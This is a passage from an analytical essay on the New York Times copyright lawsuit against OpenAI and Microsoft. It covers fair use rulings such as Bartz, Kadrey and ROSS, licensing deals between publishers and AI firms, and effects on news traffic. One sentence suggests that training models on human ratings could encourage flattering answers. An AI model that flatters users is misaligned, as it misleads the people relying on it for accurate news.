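OpenAI answers that it used the articles to learn patterns of language and facts about the world, a different purpose from informing readers. It calls the articles highly factual and mostly too old to compete with current news, since more than 95% of the Times's works in the case appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981. It argues that Browse also makes fair use of articles when it finds facts and reports them with links. As a fallback, it claims the publishers gave implied permission by not blocking its crawler through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may access. Times employees discussed the crawler in April 2023, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block it.

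The age of the archive is a good argument that the Times did not lose readers, but it does little to show that the Times lost no licensing income. OpenAI would not have wanted old articles if they had no value to AI developers. TVEyes could help the Times more on licensing than on the question of recited articles.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, supported OpenAI. The department argued that courts must assess each use separately. It reasoned that training cannot itself substitute for an article because it shows nothing to the public, and that any future output raises a separate question. It accepted that reconstructing and distributing a protected work might not be transformative, but thought a tiny share of such outputs could not justify a remedy against training. This counters Newhoff's argument that the output is a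 reason to reject fair use for the whole enterprise.

The department also appealed to national security. Newhoff had scoffed at this argument years earlier, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made it to the Copyright Office. He doubted that the country's safety depended on software for making music and pictures. His objection is weaker when applied to a general-purpose language model, but national security is also a poor basis for deciding whether a particular copy was fair.

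In October the publishers filed their opposition, arguing that the technology companies wanted to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. At the end of that month the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, noted on 2 November that the judge had not yet decided.

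OpenAI's list of filings does not specify which claims the court dismissed on 6 August 2026. The central copyright claims clearly survived, since all the parties asked for judgment on them a month later. A claim that OpenAI had unlawfully stripped copyright notices from the articles also survived.

### Newhoff's argument from Google Books

Newhoff has a second argument against fair use that does not depend on the models reproducing text. In a post on The Illusion of More, he distinguishes two ways copying can be transformative. An artist may change the expression of a work and comment on it, as the Warhol Foundation claimed Warhol did in his silkscreen of Prince. Or a company may copy works to build a tool with a new purpose, as Google did with its book search.

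Newhoff accepts that generative AI is new, perhaps revolutionary, but denies that it shares Google's justification for copying works, which was that it told people about them. In his example, a model trained on Renaissance paintings learns to make similar pictures but does not tell anyone about the paintings.

The distinction works better for pictures than for news. ChatGPT gives people information about events that came from articles, and Browse adds links to those articles. Newhoff could reply that a news reader wants the information in the story, while a Google Books user is often looking for the book. That would make ChatGPT a closer competitor, but the argument conflicts with the rule that newspapers do not own facts.

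Newhoff also asks whether a tool promotes authorship, which he regards as the purpose of copyright. If developers intend to remove people from creative work, he argues, fair use cannot protect the copying. He allows that a person might use AI with enough creative control to count as the author of the result, and that this could favour the developer. People use ChatGPT in both ways. The Times's own journalists use OpenAI's models, while other people use them to produce articles without a journalist. Newhoff anticipated this mix of uses and doubted that courts would know enough about it before they had to rule.

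### Bartz, Kadrey and ROSS

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use on the evidence before them. Neither ruling binds Judge Stein, but both weaken Newhoff's argument from Google Books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called the training transformative, "spectacularly so", without requiring the model to give readers information about the books. Newhoff responded within three days with a post called *Not So Fast: Some Oddities in the Anthropic Fair Use Opinion*.

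Bartz leaves more room for Newhoff's argument from recited articles. The plaintiffs did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot had given users infringing text, and Alsup said that such outputs would have made a different case. The Times draws a similar distinction, according to Axios. It argues that the California plaintiffs failed to show that AI outputs competed with their work, and says that ChatGPT's outputs do compete with its journalism. The chat logs make this competition hard to prove with verbatim copies, so the Times needs its evidence about search answers.

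In Kadrey v. Meta, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but gave copyright owners a new argument, market dilution. Chhabria believed that under this argument developers would often have to pay for training material, but the authors in his case had hardly argued the point and had little evidence for it. Newhoff took a similar position the following month in his post on the novelty of generative AI.

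The publishers have adopted the theory. They calculate that, at OpenAI's published prices, someone could generate a million 500-word news articles for about $6,800, or less than one cent each. They also cite Prism News, an operation with four employees and 200 AI-generated publications posing as local newsrooms and hobby sites.

The Justice Department calls the theory deeply flawed. It argues that an author has no right to be free of competition from works that copy nothing protected, and that a court that counted such competition would be protecting a whole genre. As an example, its lawyers note that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him money for her later books.

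The reply is that Didion could not write a million stories for $6,800. Under the fair use statute, courts consider the effect of a use on the potential market, and training makes output on that scale possible. But the publishers also have to connect that output to their own articles. Even if dilution is real, it could be a weak claim for the Times, because a model trained without Times articles could still write cheap local news, and a hobby site seems more likely to take readers from a small newspaper than from the Times.

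The ROSS case gives copyright owners firmer support. ROSS Intelligence copied more than 2,000 case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a competing search tool. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left market harm to a jury, then reversed himself and rejected fair use. In The Illusion of More's *Reversal in Thomson Reuters Case May Bode Well For Copyright Owners*, Newhoff welcomed the finding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against fair use. He also predicted that developers who copied entire works would lose on the second and third fair use factors. Both California judges have since found it reasonable to copy whole books for training, and the second factor may favour OpenAI because news is factual.

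Bibas found substitution even though ROSS's tool answered users with judicial opinions and did not regurgitate the Westlaw summaries. That helps the Times more than TVEyes does, because the harm can come from a competing product. But Newhoff noted that Bibas had stressed that the tool was not generative AI. The Third Circuit drew the same distinction when it ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026, according to the Rio Times article *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS had also copied from a direct competitor to build a product that did much the same job. The closest parallel in the Times's case is a chatbot that answers questions using the day's news, which is a narrower target for the lawsuit than the training of GPT-4.

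## Licensing deals and the future of journalism

Newhoff expected the lawsuit to end with OpenAI and Microsoft paying the Times for a substantial licence. Nearly three years later, in late November 2026, neither side had announced a settlement, the motions for summary judgment were still pending, and OpenAI was still accusing the newspaper of seeking an "undeserved payday". Other publishers and AI companies have signed many licensing deals of the kind he expected, and the Times has signed one with Amazon.

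### The failed talks

The Times approached Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. In its complaint, quoted by the Authors Guild, the newspaper said it wanted to explore "an amicable resolution, with commercial terms and technological guardrails". TheWrap's *New York Times Sues OpenAI, Microsoft for Copyright Infringement* reports that the Times said the talks had reached an "impasse". But OpenAI said the talks had seemed to be going well until the last exchange on 19 December, eight days before the lawsuit.

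According to OpenAI, its talks with the Times focused on showing current reporting in ChatGPT's answers, with credit to the newspaper. OpenAI said it had told the Times that its articles contributed little to training existing models and would not matter much for future ones. It was therefore offering to pay for new reporting but apparently not for the archive it had already used. Paying for past training would have made it harder to tell other publishers that it could train on their work for free.

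Like Newhoff, Cory Weinberg, an editor at the technology publication The Information, expected a deal. Weinberg called the suit "a negotiating tactic" and thought a trial would be far too risky for the Times, according to Legal Dive. The newspaper has continued the suit so far, and had spent more than $28 million on it by the time the publishers asked for sanctions in the summer of 2026, according to the Free Speech Center.

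A settlement is still plausible. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reported in June that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had ended its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement with the company. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, explained why OpenAI may also settle with the Times in an interview for The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

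OpenAI also has more to fear from a trial than it did in 2024. Filings unsealed in September 2026 include a message from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that Turley also described an "existential threat" to publishers. His opinion doesn't show how many readers publishers have lost, but OpenAI would probably not want to explain the message to a jury.

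### What AI companies have paid for

OpenAI signed its first big news deal in July 2023, five months before the Times sued. According to Fortune (2023), it licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive and gave the agency access to its technology, but neither disclosed the price. Later deals were broader. For example, Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher now called People Inc., let OpenAI train on its content and show excerpts and summaries in ChatGPT, according to Media Operator's *OpenAI’s deal streak with publishers continues*.

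Most of the known prices come from a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, agreed to a three-year deal with OpenAI worth at least $25 million to $30 million. News Corp, the Journal's owner, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

The Times made its first AI deal in May 2025, while it was suing OpenAI. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that Amazon may train its models on Times journalism, recipes and sports coverage, and may use summaries and short excerpts to answer questions through products such as Alexa. The deal excludes Wirecutter, the newspaper's product recommendation site. To Vima's article reports a price of $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, or nearly 1% of the Times's revenue in 2024.

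These sums give a rough idea of what "substantial" might mean. At News Corp's rate of about $50 million a year, an OpenAI licence would bring the Times roughly 2% of its annual revenue. Five years of that would be far less than the "billions of dollars" it is seeking in court. Newhoff named no price, but the difference helps explain why both sides might prefer to keep fighting, since the Times can hope to win much more than the market rate and OpenAI can hope to pay nothing.

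More recent contracts emphasize training less. Digiday noticed the change when OpenAI signed the Washington Post in April 2025. The announcement described plans for summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT but lacked the explicit language about training data typical of earlier deals. Kelly also sees training fading from the deals he tracks.

Meta entered the licensing market in December 2025 with seven multi-year deals. One was with People Inc., which describes the deal as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. News Corp then signed a three-year agreement with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Condé Nast, which publishes the New Yorker and Vogue, is the latest to sign with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

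Other buyers pay by use, as Amazon does in its deal with the British newspaper group Reach. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a collective licence covering many publishers. Deck (2026) explains in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that each publisher's share of the money depends on how much of its work the AI product uses and whether the product credits the source.

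Even Anthropic, which had relied on fair use for years, paid a news publisher for the first time that month when it signed with the Associated Press, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. In October, Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that the Times had joined a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for such deals.

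Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors is much larger than any of these licences, but it resolved piracy claims and did not buy the right to train on the books in future. Judge Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The payment is about 0.16% of the $965 billion valuation that the Free Speech Center gives for Anthropic.

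Anthropic's settlement supports Newhoff's forecast only in a general way. It shows that an AI company that has already lost an important ruling will pay a great deal to avoid a trial over damages. By November 2026, OpenAI had not lost such a ruling in the Times's case. If it does, the most likely subject may be how it acquired the articles, because that issue led to Anthropic's large settlement and the publishers say OpenAI used a licensed archive in ways its licence did not allow.

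### Whether a licence proves harm

The deals also matter in court because lost licence fees can count as harm, as they did for Fox in the TVEyes case. Amazon pays to use the Times's articles, so the Times can argue that it lost income when OpenAI used them without paying.

The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in 1994 against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Publishers already sold permission to photocopy through a clearing house, and the court counted the fees Texaco had not paid as a loss to the publishers. It limited this reasoning to markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

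The objection is that the argument is circular. A copyright owner can always say it would have charged for the disputed use, but it has a right to charge only if the use is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. Judge Chhabria rejected lost training fees as harm for this reason in Kadrey, and Judge Alsup also refused to count them in Bartz. Judge Bibas took the opposite view in ROSS.

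The Texaco limit makes the argument less circular, because it depends on whether people really buy and sell such licences. By 2026 they clearly did. But a contract doesn't show why the buyer signed it. An AI company might want paywalled articles, a reliable feed of current news, or protection from a lawsuit, and still believe it could have trained on public web pages for free. OpenAI takes roughly this position, since it pays publishers but says training is fair use.

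Recent deals have moved away from training, which makes this argument harder for the Times in one respect. The market is now good evidence that AI companies will pay to answer questions with current news, but weaker evidence that they will pay for training. The Amazon licence helps the Times because it expressly covers training, but Amazon pays a single sum for all the uses it licenses, and nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of that sum is for training.

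### If ChatGPT stops reciting articles

Even if OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from reproducing articles, readers would still ask it about the news. Newhoff describes its answers as "the result of probability," meaning that the program uses everything it has processed to estimate what the user wants to know. He therefore doubts its answers on a subject like Israel and Palestine, where sound reporting is mixed in with everything else.

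Newhoff blames recommendation algorithms for confirming what people already believe, and thinks a chatbot could be worse. An old search engine might lead someone to a bogus article linking vaccines to autism, but a chatbot could discuss the theory with them at length. He also puts some blame on the traditional press, saying that even the Times has sometimes sacrificed quality for speed and volume.

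The comparison is only partly convincing. A recommendation system chooses posts that it predicts will hold a person's attention, whereas a language model predicts what text will follow a prompt. Developers then train the model towards answers that people rate highly. That could encourage flattery, which would support Newhoff's fear, but also accuracy. A model also doesn't simply average its sources. It may summarise the best reporting on a war well or repeat a rumour, and one can find out which only by testing it.

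The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a related conclusion the same month in *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* (2024). They argued that similar output distracts from the real injustice, which is that AI companies profit from the work of writers and artists without consent or payment. Companies can filter out matching text and continue to profit. This challenges Newhoff's first verdict more directly than his third, because it means the Times's best evidence concerns the part of the problem that OpenAI can most easily fix.

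Their point is persuasive as an ethical argument, but it doesn't show that the lawsuit is useless. The Times also objects to unlicensed training and to live answers, and a ruling against either would greatly strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. A court probably can't get journalists paid for the facts they discover.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology policy blog Techdirt, thinks a Times victory would harm journalism. Reporters constantly read their rivals' stories and reuse the facts in them, and he argues that the Times's theory could expose newspapers, including the Times, to lawsuits for doing so. The risk would be serious if a court ruled that learning from an article infringes copyright, but much smaller if the court objected to copying millions of articles into a commercial system or to reproducing paywalled text in answers, because reporters do neither.

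### The Basbanes and Gage suit

Newhoff gives so much space to Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which he considers a weaker case, because he is concerned about the quality of information. Both men were newspaper reporters before they wrote books. Basbanes writes about literary culture, and Gage is best known for *Eleni*, a memoir of his search for the truth about his mother's death. Fortune (2024) reports that Basbanes tried the chatbots before suing and found them impressive but prone to falsehoods and poor at giving credit. The two friends sued on behalf of a proposed class of writers and sought up to $150,000 for each infringed work, according to RTTNews' *Two Authors Sue Microsoft, OpenAI Over Copyright Infringement*.

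Their complaint describes the research behind Basbanes's books. His archive, which Texas A&M University acquired in 2015, filled 365 boxes with drafts, field notebooks, transcriptions and photographic negatives that he had gathered over forty years at his own expense. If AI replaces the people who do such work, Newhoff writes, the result may be "the loss of history itself", because a model can draw on the existing record but cannot interview new witnesses.

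The boxes are much better evidence for that argument than for infringement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone earns no copyright protection, so copyright protects Basbanes's sentences but not the facts he found in forty years of research. A chatbot could restate those facts, the part of his work that took the most work to produce, and its operator would owe him nothing. Newhoff doesn't discuss this difficulty in his account of the suit.

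Licences and collaboration with authors seem reasonable to Newhoff if ChatGPT makes new and relevant use of such research. If its purpose is to supplant historians and reporters, he thinks society should let it "die on the vine". But the same product can do both. A historian may use it to search thousands of documents, while someone else asks it for a summary of the historian's book and never buys a copy. Newhoff's test would be easier to apply to particular uses of ChatGPT than to OpenAI as a whole.

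### Traffic, income and accuracy since 2024

In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a 2026 speech to news executives, the Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, gave figures that mostly support Newhoff's pessimism. Traffic to the largest newspapers tracked by Comscore had fallen by more than 45% on average over four years. One study found that AI products sent publishers 96% less referral traffic than Google search. Sulzberger has an obvious stake in the subject, and the Comscore figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects newspapers. He also said the United States had lost about three quarters of its journalists over two decades, and most of those years came before ChatGPT.

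Microsoft's click-through rates for the Times's and the Daily News's sites were 83% to 93% lower in Copilot than in ordinary Bing search, according to Davies and Guaglione's account of filings unsealed in September. People may ask the two products different kinds of questions, so the gap may overstate the number of readers lost. It is still too large to dismiss, although OpenAI's economist found no such effect on people who had started using ChatGPT.

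This lawsuit is less likely to reverse the decline because Google's AI summaries also reduce clicks to publishers' sites, and Google is not a defendant. A licence between the Times and OpenAI would not change those summaries, but a ruling against answers built from live articles might give publishers some leverage over Google.

Licensing has brought substantial income to a few large companies. News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta could be worth about $100 million a year in total. Davies notes that People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. But Sulzberger said that AI companies had offered many smaller publishers nothing, and that the vast majority of publishers expected no significant income from them. The Times spends more than $2 billion a year on journalism, so Amazon's fee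 covers only about 1% of that. A deal with OpenAI on similar terms would confirm Newhoff's second verdict but do little to settle his third.

Sulzberger cited research by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, which found significant problems in nearly half of AI assistants' answers about the news. Those problems include missing or misleading sources as well as factual errors, so the figure doesn't mean that half the answers were false. The study also tested assistants in 2025, and they are well behind those of late 2026. It supports Newhoff's worry that chatbots can make good reporting less reliable by the time it reaches readers. It doesn't test his claim that chatbots reinforce people's existing beliefs, as he thinks YouTube and Facebook do.

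OpenAI denies that its products are bad for journalism. It says the industry's financial troubles predate ChatGPT and points to its work with newsrooms, including a programme announced in September 2026 to help Ukrainian publishers. It also notes that the Times used its technology in reporting that won a Pulitzer Prize. Sulzberger agrees that AI can help reporters, and his newspaper also uses it to edit and distribute stories. A tool that lets a reporter read ten thousand pages of records in a day is good for journalism, but the newspaper still needs enough readers or licence income to employ the reporter.
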